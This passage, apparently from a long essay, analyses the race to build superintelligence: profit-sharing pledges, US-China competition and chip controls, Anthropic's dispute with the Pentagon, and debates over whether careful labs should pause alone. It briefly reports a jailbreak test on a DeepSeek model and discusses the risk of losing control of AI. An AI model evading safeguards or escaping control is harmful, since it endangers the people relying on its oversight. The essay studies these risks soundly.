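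A binding contract would be stronger than the voluntary pledges of Anthropic's founders if it named someone with the right and the money to sue. But a company could reduce its payments by spending its profits on more computers or by moving those profits to a business that had not signed. It might also renegotiate before the money arrived, much as OpenAI dropped its profit cap. A company with a superintelligence might be too powerful for any court to compel.

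The clause covers only companies that sign it. It does not guarantee anyone a share, because the money could go to causes that leave out many of the people who bore the risk. Even an equal payment of $31 would not buy an expensive treatment. The clause would also provide nothing if a launch failed, because nobody would be left to pay.

### Open Global Investment

Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, proposes spreading ownership instead. One or more companies would build AGI under safety rules set by a government, with stronger corporate governance and protection against governments seizing their property. People worldwide could buy shares, and further international agreements could supplement the arrangement. Bostrom calls the model "basically the status quo" and is not strongly convinced of it. According to *open global investment comparisons and critique*,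 both individuals and foreign governments could invest, and Bostrom considers the model robust because it relies on well-tested property rights.

Courts already enforce property rights, which gives this proposal an advantage over a new kind of promise. Wide ownership might also make the race less intense, since a country with a large stake in a rival's company would lose less if that company won. But a share does not entitle its owner to any particular dividend, and at Anthropic it brings almost no power over decisions. The company's home government could also tax away foreign shareholders' gains or seize their shares, and they would have difficulty stopping it.

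The larger problem is that people need money to buy shares. According to the World Inequality Report 2022, the poorest half of humanity owns about 2% of the world's wealth and the richest tenth owns 76%. If ownership of AGI companies followed the same pattern, a gain of $10 trillion would bring about $49 to each person in the poorest half and $9,300 to each person in the richest tenth. Shares are also not a bargain if their price already reflects the gains investors expect. A government could buy shares for all its citizens, but the poorest governments have the least to spend.

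Both proposals distribute money, but Bostrom's case for accepting the risk depends on medicine. A commitment to supply life-extending treatments at cost in every country would match his argument more closely, although somebody would still have to enforce it. The best time to make any such commitment is before the launch, when nobody knows who will be in the fortunate tenth and almost everyone therefore has a selfish reason to want the gains shared. After the launch, the people who control the treatments will no longer have that reason.

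## The national version: a democratic lead over China

A share in the gains from superintelligence would be worth little to people whose country was controlled by another. Fear of this motivates the national version of the better-developer argument, in which the better party is a country or alliance, usually the United States and other democracies, and the rival is China.

Unlike a company, a government can make every developer on its territory slow down. So if the United States argues that someone else will build superintelligence anyway, that someone must be abroad. A government that won the race could also restrain the losers, which a careful company in Polborn's model cannot do. But it could use the same power against its own citizens, and its rival has nuclear weapons.

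### The entente

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an early case for an American lead in his June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He expected superintelligence to bring a military advantage comparable only with that of nuclear weapons, and feared that a dictatorship with superintelligence might rule permanently. He also thought a healthy lead would make AI safer, because the United States could "cash in" part of it to do extra alignment work once AI began to improve itself. He thought Washington could then oversee an international safety regime from a position of strength.

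Four months later, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei proposed what he called an entente. A coalition of democracies would secure its own supply of chips, keep chips from its adversaries and develop AI quickly. It would use AI to gain military superiority, and offer a share of the benefits to every country that supported it. Amodei hoped that the coalition would grow until its remaining adversaries were better off accepting the offer than competing. He called the result an "eternal 1991", after the year the Soviet Union collapsed (quoted in Katzke and Futerman, *The Manhattan Trap*, 2025). The United States' four-year monopoly on atomic weapons did not produce such a bargain.

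Amodei later proposed limits on what the coalition may do. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* summarises his January 2026 essay as a demand that democracies use AI only in ways that do not make them more like their autocratic adversaries. He favoured using AI to weaken autocracies from within, but was more hesitant about autonomous weapons because, as The Decoder reports, they could leave too few "fingers on the button". One person might be able to order an army of drones to fire on a crowd, with no soldiers who could refuse.

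In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) still wanted only limited rules for developers until there was stronger evidence of danger. By September he wanted the whole field to slow down, but he continued to support export controls on chips.

### Leading by holding the rival back

Amodei has a reason for combining a slowdown at home with restrictions on China's access to chips. He told ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, that if the two countries were evenly matched at every stage, it would be rational for both to keep pushing ahead and nothing would stop them. On this view, a country needs a lead to be able to act cautiously.

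Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper published in May, sets out how democracies could secure a lead over China in AI. It estimates that American models were at least several months ahead of Chinese ones, and that tighter controls could extend the lead to 12 to 24 months. Chips matter most because developers need them to train models and to test new ideas. The paper cites forecasts that Huawei would produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and that with stronger restrictions America would have about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector. Chhabra (2025), testifying to a Senate committee for Anthropic, called access to chips and chipmaking tools the most significant factor in China's progress that the United States could control.

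The paper also gives evidence that Chinese developers are less careful. Only three of the 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety evaluations by 2025. In an American government test using a common trick for evading safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. But such tests measure how easily outsiders can misuse a model. A developer whose model refuses malicious requests may still lose control of a superintelligence.

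This version of the argument avoids some common objections. *Against racing to AGI* identifies avoiding any restraint on its own developers and slowing its competitors as the two priorities of a country that races. Amodei now rejects the first and keeps the second. Slowing a rival can lengthen a lead without extra haste at home, so it should add less danger than speeding up. An 18-month lead would also leave enough time for the 1.3-year pause in Bostrom's scenario.

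However, someone would still have to choose to use the lead for safety. In the future Anthropic hopes for, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead in 2028 "and the lead is growing". A country that paused for safety would see its lead shrink. The paper says the lead would give democracies breathing room to set rules, but it does not say how much of that lead they should give up, or who would make them do so.

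The controls are not secure either. According to the same paper, prosecutors have charged three people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China, and Chinese companies train models on American chips in Southeast Asian data centres. They also copy American models by collecting the models' answers through thousands of fraudulent accounts. Amodei himself has written that measures such as export controls and transparency laws "are not enough".

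### Why a decisive lead could be self-defeating

Katzke and Futerman accept, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that governments know this. They then consider how a rational rival would react. If China expected an American system to disable its nuclear deterrent, it would have reason to attack American data centres and chip factories before the system was ready. It might use cyberattacks or conventional weapons in the hope of avoiding nuclear retaliation.

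The United States would escape this danger if China did not know what was at stake, but then the two countries would not be racing. The United States could try to hide the project, but the data centres and electricity it needs would be hard to conceal. China might also hold back from attacking if it thought it could still win, but only in a race so close that the United States had no lead that would give it time for safety work. If China can steal American models, the lead disappears. Preventing theft would protect the lead but give China more reason to attack.

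Defenders of a lead can reply that nuclear powers do not attack each other lightly. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung find it hard to imagine either country starting a war to stop something that looks harmless, and think leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. But they add that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and that a government might take the same risk if it could see a rival's AI rapidly improving itself. A race would also raise tensions over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

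A decisive advantage would probably require AI to improve extremely fast, because other states could copy or obstruct a system that improved slowly. People are most likely to lose control of AI when it improves that fast. Even if the system stayed under control, the few people in charge of it would have a decisive advantage over other Americans as well as over China. Katzke and Futerman think that a race to save democracy from a foreign dictator could therefore produce a dictator at home, especially since the developers would have to work quickly and in secret.

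Anthropic can avoid much of this argument because it denies in its paper that there is a point at which one side wins for good. A modest, temporary lead would frighten China less, but it would also protect democracies less, so it cannot justify such large risks. Anyone who claims both that the lead would be modest and that the future of democracy depends on it has to explain how a lead could be that decisive without giving a rival good reason to fear it.

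### National survival and everyone else's

In an example from Katzke and Futerman, the United States is about to build a superintelligence and puts the risk of losing control of it at 10%. It sees a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States holds back, which would lead to either a loss of control or Chinese supremacy. It regards these two outcomes as equally bad. A state that cares only about its own survival would build, because 10% is less than 20%.

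The decision is less secure than it looks. Suppose that building also carries a 5% risk of a major war and, if nobody loses control, a 10% risk of ending American democracy. The chance of avoiding all three disasters is then

0.95 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 77%,

so the total risk of building is 23%, which is higher than the risk of holding back. Alternatively, suppose that American restraint would halve the chance of China building. Then holding back carries a risk of 10%, and building gains nothing even before one counts war and dictatorship. These additional figures are invented, but the original comparison left both effects out.

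A developer that claims to act for humanity should also ask how the choice looks from Brazil or Kenya. To people there, Chinese supremacy may be bad but is hardly equivalent to extinction. If a loss of control means extinction and China would be as likely to lose control as the United States, American restraint leaves a 2% chance of extinction and an 18% chance of Chinese supremacy. Building raises the chance of extinction to 10% and removes the chance of Chinese supremacy. Let S be the harm of Chinese supremacy and E the harm of extinction. Even if American supremacy did no harm at all, building would be better for the world only if

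0.10E < 0.02E + 0.18S,

which means that Chinese supremacy would have to be at least 44% as bad as the death of everyone. If China were three times as likely as the United States to lose control, the figure would fall to 29%, so evidence that Chinese developers are careless does help the case for a lead.

People disagree widely about S. The essay *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* finds Amodei's reasoning strange, because he concedes that the Chinese would probably suffer most from AI-enabled repression. It argues that a government can be brutal at home without threatening other countries. Defenders can answer that a government no longer dependent on soldiers and policemen might behave differently abroad, and that permanent repression of 1.4 billion people would be a catastrophe even if it never spread beyond China. But an American victory would free them only if the United States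 then overthrew or transformed the Chinese government, which China would risk war to prevent.

### Whether the winner would dominate

*Against racing to AGI* also questions whether the first country to build AGI would dominate the rest. Suppose AI advances through a series of levels. A country at level 30 might overpower one at level 15, but not one at level 29. The leader would therefore need a long lead, and a rival could end that lead overnight by stealing the leader's AI. Experts generally place AI companies at level two or three on a five-level security scale, and only level five would stop a determined attack by a major state.

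Very rapid AI self-improvement could still produce a long lead, but it would also bring the higher risk of losing control that Katzke and Futerman describe. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that even a perfectly obedient AGI would leave other dangers, including misuse, preventive war and a gradual transfer of power to machines. Governments have to deal with these dangers through laws and agreements, and faster AI progress does not make those quicker to negotiate.

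Racing also weakens the safety research meant to make winning safe. If models advance twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each one before a stronger model replaces it. Tests that show a model is dangerous are of little use if the country has decided it cannot stop. Anthropic's case for studying the strongest models supports building them, but not replacing them quickly.

One alternative to racing is deterrence. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang proposed in 2025 that states threaten to sabotage any rival project nearing superintelligence, a strategy they call mutual assured AI malfunction. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are undecided about it, noting that sabotage could become harder. If AI made data centres secure against hackers, only missiles would be left as a threat. Better algorithms would also eventually make very large data centres unnecessary, leaving no obvious target.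 Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum prefer cooperation, and take no position on what a country should do if its rival is certain to race.

### Whether each side can trust the other

They think such certainty is unrealistic, because one country's choice affects the other's. They give each side 5 points if both hold back and 1 if both race. A country that races alone gets 3, and the country it leaves behind gets 0. If p is the chance that the rival will hold back, then restraint is the better choice when

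5p > 3p + (1 − p),

or when p is above one third. *The Manhattan Trap* describes the same kind of game with larger gains from cooperation. Two payoffs in its table are the wrong way round, but with those corrected, a country needs to be only 11% confident in its rival.

Such numbers are illustrations in both papers, and much depends on how bad it is to be left behind. If being left behind is worth −5 instead of 0, restraint is better only when p is above 75%. Defenders of a lead can accept the critics' framework and still think p is lower than that for China.

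Inspections could raise p. Katzke and Futerman think that a superintelligence project would be easier to monitor than AI in general, because it would need exceptionally large data centres and would be separate from the civilian economy. The first reason still holds, but the second is weaker now because, in 2026, the companies nearest to superintelligence sell their best models to millions of customers and use the same models to develop the next ones. Inspectors of such work would also learn a lot about the country's economy and defences, a problem that has often prevented arms control.

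Researchers also disagree about whether China is trying to win. Rendall and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that China did not obviously talk or behave as if it were racing to superintelligence, and that most talk of a race came from the United States. They pointed out that Washington had repeatedly loosened its own chip controls. Anthropic replies that Beijing has spent tens of billions of dollars on AI and chips and is preparing its army to use them. That shows that China wants to be strong in AI, as most countries do, but not that it would pursue superintelligence even if the United States stopped short of it.

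President Trump talks as if the race were real. On 29 September he said, "Whoever wins super intelligence wins," and added that there would probably be no second place, according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*. But Tom's Hardware's *US and China propose hotline to de-escalate AI threats* reports that his Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, met the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York earlier that month, and that they proposed a system for warning each other about dangerous AI.

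China was less keen on slowing development, and suggested that a slowdown could be a way to hold back Chinese AI. This suspicion is understandable when the most prominent advocate of slowing down also wants to keep China from buying chips. Chinese officials and state media have called the export controls futile. But executives at Chinese AI companies say the chip shortage hurts them badly, so Anthropic suspects that the officials are trying to influence American policy. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, was more hopeful, and argued in 2025 that the two countries could keep AI under control if they worked together.

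### The hotline and the White House accord

Xi Jinping visited Washington from 23 to 25 September, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*. The two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI, with another round due in November, and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical announcements from both sides, except that the White House uses Trump's preferred name for AI, "super intelligence". Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) note in *Before the first AI crisis* that the summit ended without a formal agreement on AI.

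The channel could prevent a war that starts with an AI accident. If an American AI agent accidentally broke into a Chinese hospital's computers, Washington could explain what had happened before Beijing treated it as an attack. But both governments must first require their own companies to report such incidents, and then agree on which are serious enough to pass on, as the consultant Paul Triolo told VOA in *US, China plan AI incident channel*. The channel does not slow AI development in either country or let either one inspect the other's data centres.

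Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official quoted in the same article, thinks this may be about as much as the two countries can currently agree on. He thinks China is close enough behind to believe it can catch up, which makes cooperation harder. His view supports Anthropic's claim that a longer lead would help safety talks. But fear of a long lead might also drive China to attack, and no one knows how long a lead could get before it became more dangerous than helpful.

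The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump signed four days after Xi's visit, covers only American companies. The heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI also signed it. Microsoft's head and Amazon's founder attended but did not sign. Each company that signed promises internal controls on its models, a team to check that the controls work, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee the process. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that nobody can enforce it. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, it specifies no common auditor or testing method.

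If the companies keep their promises, the accord will narrow the gap in safety between American rivals and so weaken each company's reason to beat the others. It does little to support the national argument, because none of the four measures limits how fast a company may develop AI or obliges it to use a lead for safety. Aschenbrenner assumed that the US government would want to use its lead for safety. Rendall and colleagues doubt this, because the Trump administration has announced that it seeks global dominance in AI but has shown little interest in whether a superintelligence would be aligned.

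### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The entente also depends on democratic governments accepting the limits that Amodei proposed for them. Anthropic, which had a $200 million contract with the Pentagon, asked for assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that lets it keep a company's products out of defence work.

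Courts have so far disagreed about the designation. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for what Anthropic had said. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. The Next Web reported that Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case. The ruling still stood in mid-November, according to a commentary by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

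The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. But a developer's values can't affect how a customer uses a model after the sale unless the developer keeps some of that ability. If the ruling survives, the ability will be a legal ground for excluding a careful developer, even though it is the safeguard that makes such a developer worth having.

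Anthropic kept its values under pressure, at some cost, which is evidence in its favour. But its refusal may not protect anyone from surveillance if the Pentagon can buy a similar model from a company that sets no conditions. So a careful developer's victory over its American rivals would do less for the world than its record suggests, because the government would still decide how to use the technology.

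The government also has a serious argument. Voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company, and a private veto over the armed forces would itself be unaccountable power. Anthropic says in its own policy paper that democratically elected governments should be responsible for the rules on AI. Its dispute with the US government shows how much that principle depends on the government restraining itself. Congress could resolve part of the conflict by writing the limits into law. A clause in Anthropic's contract can bind the Pentagon only when it uses Claude, whereas a legal ban on mass surveillance with AI would apply whichever company supplied the model.

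## Whether a careful developer must stop alone: the dispute of autumn 2026

In autumn 2026 no government had made its developers stop, so researchers who thought the race too dangerous had to decide whether to stop on their own.

On 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, announced that he was leaving the company. He did not want to contribute to a race with OpenAI to build systems that people might be unable to control. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote in a post quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right that AI could kill everyone. Hubinger put the chance of this above 10% within a decade and said that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. But he believed that the company was trying its best, and he did not resign.

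David Robinson left OpenAI by early October, calling its culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and slowing down when necessary. On 8 October Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, published the appeal *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. Coxon pledged in November to donate his Anthropic shares, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #195*, so he does not intend to profit from the race he criticised.

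Rotblat said he left the Manhattan Project because the rival had dropped out. Coxon left while the rival was still racing, which makes his choice harder to justify by its results.

### If I don't do it, someone else will

The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this excuse in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975). In one of his examples, a scientist takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons. The scientist agrees it would be better if nobody did the work, but says that someone equally competent would otherwise take the job. Glover thought the excuse had some force. If the weapons would be just as deadly either way, someone who judges acts by their results cannot object to the scientist's contribution to them. But taking the job may have other bad effects, such as making it easier for the next scientist to do the same, and refusing it may encourage others to refuse.

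Glover was harsher about the excuse that one person's contribution is too small to matter. He imagined a hundred hungry bandits who find a hundred villagers about to eat, each with a bowl of a hundred beans. If each bandit takes one bowl, each harms somebody. If each instead takes one bean from every bowl, no villager could notice what any one bandit took, but the villagers still go hungry. Glover concluded that a small share in a large harm counts in proportion to the size of the share. By that reasoning, a developer that raises the risk of extinction by a tenth of a percentage point does as much expected harm as killing about 8 million people.

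The argument that someone else would do the same work fully excuses a developer only if rivals would replace all of it. If they would replace nine-tenths, the developer is still responsible for the remaining tenth, even if that is small compared with the whole race.

Some people would refuse even if their refusal changed nothing. Glover found this attitude in the Russian novelist Solzhenitsyn, who wrote that lies might come to rule the world, but not through him. Glover distrusted the attitude because it can put a person's own moral purity ahead of the people who will suffer.

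Bernard Williams defended such refusals in *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973). In his example, a chemist named George, who has poor health and small children, cannot find work. An older colleague can get him a job in a laboratory that studies chemical and biological weapons, which George opposes. If George refuses, the job will go to a man without such scruples, who will probably pursue the research more zealously. A utilitarian, who judges acts by how much good they do overall, has to say that George obviously should accept the job.

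Williams disagreed. He thought utilitarians assume what he called negative responsibility, the view that people are as responsible for what they fail to prevent as for what they do. On this view, George would have to abandon one of his deepest convictions whenever another person's behaviour made that useful. Williams thought this was an attack on George's integrity, because it separated his actions from the commitments that make his life his own.

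Williams did not think integrity should always prevail. In a companion example, a captain is about to shoot twenty villagers, but will free nineteen if a visitor named Jim shoots the other one. Williams thought Jim should probably do it, though he denied that this was as obvious as utilitarians suppose. AI resembles Jim's case more than George's in the number of lives at stake, but Jim knows that the man he shoots would have died anyway, while a developer does not know what its rivals would do without it or whether its own system would be any safer.

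George's case also differs from the AI race because George would do good by working slowly, whereas a careful developer that works slowly loses its lead. To resemble that developer, George would have to take the job and outdo the keener man, hoping to lock the weapon away once he had finished it.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith faced a choice somewhat like George's in 2025, when he left the grantmaker Open Philanthropy for Anthropic to help design Claude's character. In a public essay, he put the chance that this technology would destroy humanity's future at 10% or more. He also thought no company had a plan for superintelligence that a prudent civilisation would accept. He took the job mainly because he thought the work was important, since AI systems may come to have great influence and somebody has to choose their values. Carlsmith would work on making the technology safer, whereas George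 would have worked on the weapon. But the distinction isn't perfect, because a better-behaved Claude also attracts customers, whose money pays for the next model.

If everyone with Carlsmith's doubts took Bengio's advice, the people who worry least would decide what Claude values, but if nobody took it, the companies would have no reason to fear losing their most careful staff. In 2023, OpenAI's employees forced the board to reinstate Sam Altman by threatening to leave together. Worried researchers might therefore have more influence by agreeing in advance on what would make them all leave than by resigning one at a time.

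### Why Alexander thinks stopping alone does harm

Alexander wrote *Against SURA* in reply to people who share many of his fears about superintelligence. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, he objects to three of their demands:

- Companies that take alignment seriously must stop, even if they expect others to keep racing.
- Employees who take it seriously must resign, whatever their job and even if their company is better than its competitors.
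- Countries that take it seriously must ban or heavily restrict AI progress, even if they expect other countries, such as China, to continue.

He describes people who make these demands as having "no plan for what happens if race dynamics continue anyway".

His first choice is a global pause, which he calls Plan A after a proposal by the AI Futures Project, a research group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI. According to Semafor's *View*, the United States and China would pause frontier research for a couple of years, with elaborate measures to prevent cheating. Semafor's columnist found the plan far from hostile to AI or economic growth, but thought the cooperation it needed sounded like a fairy tale.

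Alexander had described a similar agreement in *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a satirical dialogue on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. Each country would monitor the other's data centres, and the two would agree on what would start and end the pause. People could keep using existing chatbots. In the dialogue, the plan's supporter cannot get his opponent to consider it, because the opponent keeps replying that America cannot pause unilaterally. Someone who has often had that conversation has a practical reason not to want campaigners to demand a unilateral pause.

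If Plan A fails, Alexander falls back on Plan C, in which the careful companies spend their joint lead on alignment. He thinks Plan A will probably fail, so a large part of humanity's chance of a good outcome depends on Plan C. Public alarm, educated politicians and better ways to verify compliance would help Plan A most, while Plan C needs leading companies that take alignment seriously.

A campaign for companies to stop unilaterally appeals mainly to the companies and employees that Plan C needs. Suppose two careful companies are ahead of the nearest careless rival, one by six months and the other by two. If the leading company stops for good, at most two months remain for alignment work instead of six. If both stop, the careless company takes the lead and Plan C is over. A company can also lose its most careful employees this way, since those most likely to resign over safety are those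 who care about it most. Alexander thinks this damage would achieve nothing, because he expects the campaign to hurt Plan A as well.

Mowshowitz agrees that a completely successful campaign would ruin Plan C. He also agrees that people need a fallback because a global pause may well not happen, and considers this Alexander's strongest point. But he says no campaign will succeed completely, and a few more resignations could help or hurt Plan C. He expects reasonable versions of the campaign to help both plans. He accepts that the world as a whole should prepare for both, but not that every person or group must. Some people can demand that companies stop while others prepare in case the companies don't.

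There is some evidence that resignations attract attention. In *AI #189*, Mowshowitz describes a "preference cascade", in which people voice private doubts as they see others doing so. He mentions Robinson's resignation, a day of testimony in New York and an article in New York Magazine as recent developments. But by December no country had stopped the race. Staying does not guarantee influence either, since OpenAI fired three safety employees at about the time of these developments.

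### A pause that ends if nobody joins

Alexander had made fun of people who attack a unilateral pause when someone proposes a mutual one. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, accuses him of also attacking the wrong proposal. Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, thinks that Alexander's objections fail against a pause with limits. His version works like this:

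1. A frontier developer announces that it has stopped research on making its models more capable. It halts either its large training runs alone, or those and smaller experiments with the same purpose.
2. The company defines the pause for itself, in terms of its own teams and projects. This is much easier than negotiating a definition with everyone else. It offers to work with other companies and countries to strengthen the definition, so that it gradually becomes compatible with what they do.
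3. The company moves the affected staff to alignment and product work instead of dismissing them.
4. If the pause does not lead others to pause, training resumes.

This plan avoids much of the damage Alexander fears. The careful staff stay, the company keeps earning money and alignment gets more researchers. If a company with a four-month lead waited six weeks for its rivals to respond, and none did, it would still be about eleven weeks ahead.

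Irving also says that Alexander gets the game theory wrong. Irving argues that a promise to pause if others pause has its own difficulty, even though it might seem easier to get from a company than an immediate pause because it requires no action until the others act. To keep the promise, a company must act on ambiguous evidence about what its rivals are doing and how they will respond, and companies tend not to act on such evidence.

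Evidence that rivals have stopped could be ambiguous. A rival might cancel its largest training run but keep experimenting on a smaller scale, or describe a new model as an update to an old one. A company that did not want to stop could always find a reason to think its rivals had not really stopped. OpenAI's promise to assist a careful rival has the same weakness.

Conditional promises can also produce a deadlock. If each of two companies promises to pause once the other has paused, both can keep their promises and still race forever. One of them has to pause first, and Irving's plan reduces what that company would lose.

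Rivals can wait for his proposed pause to end, so it may influence them less than the convincing commitment to go slowly in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model. Its success also depends on the rivals' preferences. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a pause could succeed in Trust, where each side wants to pause if the other does, but not in Preemption, where both race regardless. A trial pause is one of the few ways to find out which case describes the companies. The result might still be unclear, since a rival that kept going might have done so because it doubted that the pause was real.

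OpenAI and Anthropic both delayed some work in 2026, which shows that a frontier developer can survive stopping for a few weeks. To try Irving's plan, a company would also have to invite its rivals to stop too and say that it would keep waiting if they did.

### Rules that all sides could follow

Buterin objects to Plan C even if it would work for the side that adopts it. He argues in *Contra Scott on SURA* that people should treat others in ways that would make the world better if everyone did the same, a principle he traces to the Golden Rule and Kant. He says he learned much of this from Alexander's own essays.

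One of those essays distinguishes symmetric weapons such as violence, which work equally well for good people and bad ones, from asymmetric weapons such as logical debate, which favours whoever is right when people do it properly. Alexander had written that people who rely on symmetric weapons can win only by coincidence. Buterin thinks Plan C is the opposite of the asymmetric ideal. He compares it with an American entrepreneur's openly domineering call to win the AI race and finds that Alexander's version, though regretful, is much the same in practice.

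Racing may be even worse than a symmetric weapon, which helps careful and careless developers equally. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, every increase in safety lowers a team's score, so teams that take less care are more likely to win. Published safety research is closer to an asymmetric weapon, because it helps careful developers more than those who ignore it.

Buterin also thinks that the San Francisco Bay Area's AI intellectual scene has moved from "large-coalition" to "small-coalition" thinking. People who want a large coalition look for terms that most others, including people they distrust, could accept. Those who prefer a small one want a trusted few to hold power at the decisive moment, as Lenin did with his vanguard party. Buterin fears a future in which a small group in one country decides who becomes a second-class citizen. He therefore sympathises with laboratories in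 China and elsewhere that publish their models' weights, the files needed to run a model, and he does not take seriously the American complaint that they are "distillation attackers" who copy other companies' models. But publishing weights has a serious drawback, because nobody can recall them if a model turns out to be dangerous.

In his reply to Buterin, which Pace reproduces, Alexander denies that people who have tried their hardest to reach an agreement should then pressure the better side to surrender.

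The disagreement is partly about what a rule for everyone requires when others are breaking it. Alexander considered this in an earlier essay, *What Deontological Bars?* A deontological bar is a rule that people should obey even when breaking it seems likely to do good. He thinks one forbids assassinating elected leaders, because far more people believe they can foresee the results than can.

Alexander then looks for a general test. One option is to ask what would happen if everyone did the same. This explains the rule against assassination, but it also suggests that Ukraine should abolish its army, since the world would be better if every country did. Another is to forbid people only from being the first to break a working norm. That solves the Ukraine problem, but it would let him spread useful falsehoods on his blog, because plenty of other writers already do. His compromise is that people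 should not do what would be bad if everyone did it, unless the norm against it has broken down so badly that those who keep it will lose to those who don't.

By this test, Alexander concludes that people may support the most responsible AI company, because so many companies are already building AI. He admits that the same reasoning would let someone become a concentration camp guard to be slightly less brutal than the others. He also admits that people who want to break a norm will be eager to believe that it no longer works.

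Another problem with his test is that each careful company that joins the race weakens the norm against building, which makes it easier for later ones to excuse themselves. The exception is also meant for people who would otherwise lose to an enemy, but if the AI itself may win the race, a developer that keeps building may lose too.

### Competing analogies

In his reply to Buterin, Alexander adds three comparisons to the one with Ukraine, each a case in which withdrawing alone would strengthen someone worse. He supports the Democrats as the lesser evil, although he thinks both American parties lie constantly. He would not ask a country to scrap its nuclear weapons while its enemies kept theirs. He stays on Twitter, although he wishes nobody used it, because bad people would dominate public debate if good people left.

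In Pace's own analogies, the better party creates a second source of the same danger, as the citizens' militia does in his Mexican example. He answers the comparison with nuclear disarmament by imagining a world where firing more than 100 nuclear weapons would cause human extinction. Badistan is secretly building enough weapons to threaten everyone and take power from Goodistan. Thirdistan finds out and does the same, planning to seize power first and then disarm Badistan. Pace asks whether Goodistan should reward or punish Thirdistan if it foils Badistan's plot.

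He answers the Twitter comparison by imagining a social network so addictive that its users are dying. Some people build an equally deadly rival and promise to make it safe once everyone has joined. Finally, he imagines an employee whose AI safety company starts building a doomsday device because a competitor is building one. The company's excuse is that its people are more upstanding and "slightly smarter about safety".

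The two sets of analogies differ in whether the better side's success would itself be dangerous. The doomsday device would threaten to kill everyone no matter who built it, while a Ukrainian victory would not. Alexander's comparisons fit well if a careful developer would probably succeed in aligning superintelligence, and Pace's do if it would probably fail. Their apparent disagreement about loyalty and surrender is largely about how hard alignment is.

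Two of Pace's analogies also assume that somebody has the power to stop both sides. Mexico's government can arrest the militia as well as the cartels, and Goodistan can punish Thirdistan. If a government or group of governments could stop all AI developers, Alexander would want it to, since that is his Plan A. The doomsday company is a better test of his view because the employee has no such authority to call on. If Alexander replied that quitting would leave the competitor's device unopposed, he would have to explain how a second device protects anyone from the first.

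### What a developer needs to justify

Mowshowitz thinks that people building something that might kill everyone should stop unless they have an exceptionally good reason to continue. He is not a deontologist, and he accepts that people sometimes have to do a somewhat evil thing because the alternative is worse, but he wants them to admit that it is evil. On this view, a developer that thought its participation reduced the chance of catastrophe from 30% to 29%, and knew that both figures were guesses, would not have an exceptionally good reason to continue.

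Alexander had compared working for an AI company to using its products, since customers also help pay for the race. Mowshowitz is appalled by the comparison and thinks developing the technology is much worse than paying for a subscription. He completely rejects the excuse that someone else would do the evil thing anyway, which makes him stricter than Glover.

But Glover's example of the beans suggests that customers are not entirely innocent. A customer who pays $200 a month provides about one part in 28 million of Anthropic's revenue, at its rate in the third quarter of 2026. Suppose, using an invented figure, that a year of Anthropic's work adds one percentage point to the risk of extinction, or about 80 million expected deaths. The customer's proportional share is then about three expected deaths, though money is a crude measure of responsibility. An employee's share would be far larger,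 which supports Mowshowitz's distinction, but the calculation also makes Alexander's comparison stronger than Mowshowitz allows.

### Disagreements about facts

People who agree completely about morality can still disagree about whether a developer should stop alone. The forum post *Plan 1 and Plan 2* observes that people are more likely to work on stopping the race if they expect it to end in catastrophe, and less likely if they think a little safety effort would be enough.

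A short calculation shows how much depends on such expectations. Let a be the chance of a global pause if a careful developer keeps building, and let g be the amount by which stopping alone would raise it. Let s be the chance of a good outcome with a global pause, and f the chance without one. Finally, let l be the amount by which f falls if the careful developer stops. Stopping alone improves the overall chance of a good outcome if

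g(s − f + l) > (1 − a)l.

The left-hand side is the gain from making a global pause more likely, and the right-hand side is the damage to the fallback. The table uses assumed values of 10% for a and 95% for s.

| Case | Chance of a good outcome without a global pause (f) | Loss if the developer stops (l) | Rise in the chance of a global pause needed (g) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimist, permanent stop | 75% | 10 points | 30 points |
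| Optimist, trial pause | 75% | 2 points | 8 points |
| Pessimist, permanent stop | 15% | 5 points | 5 points |

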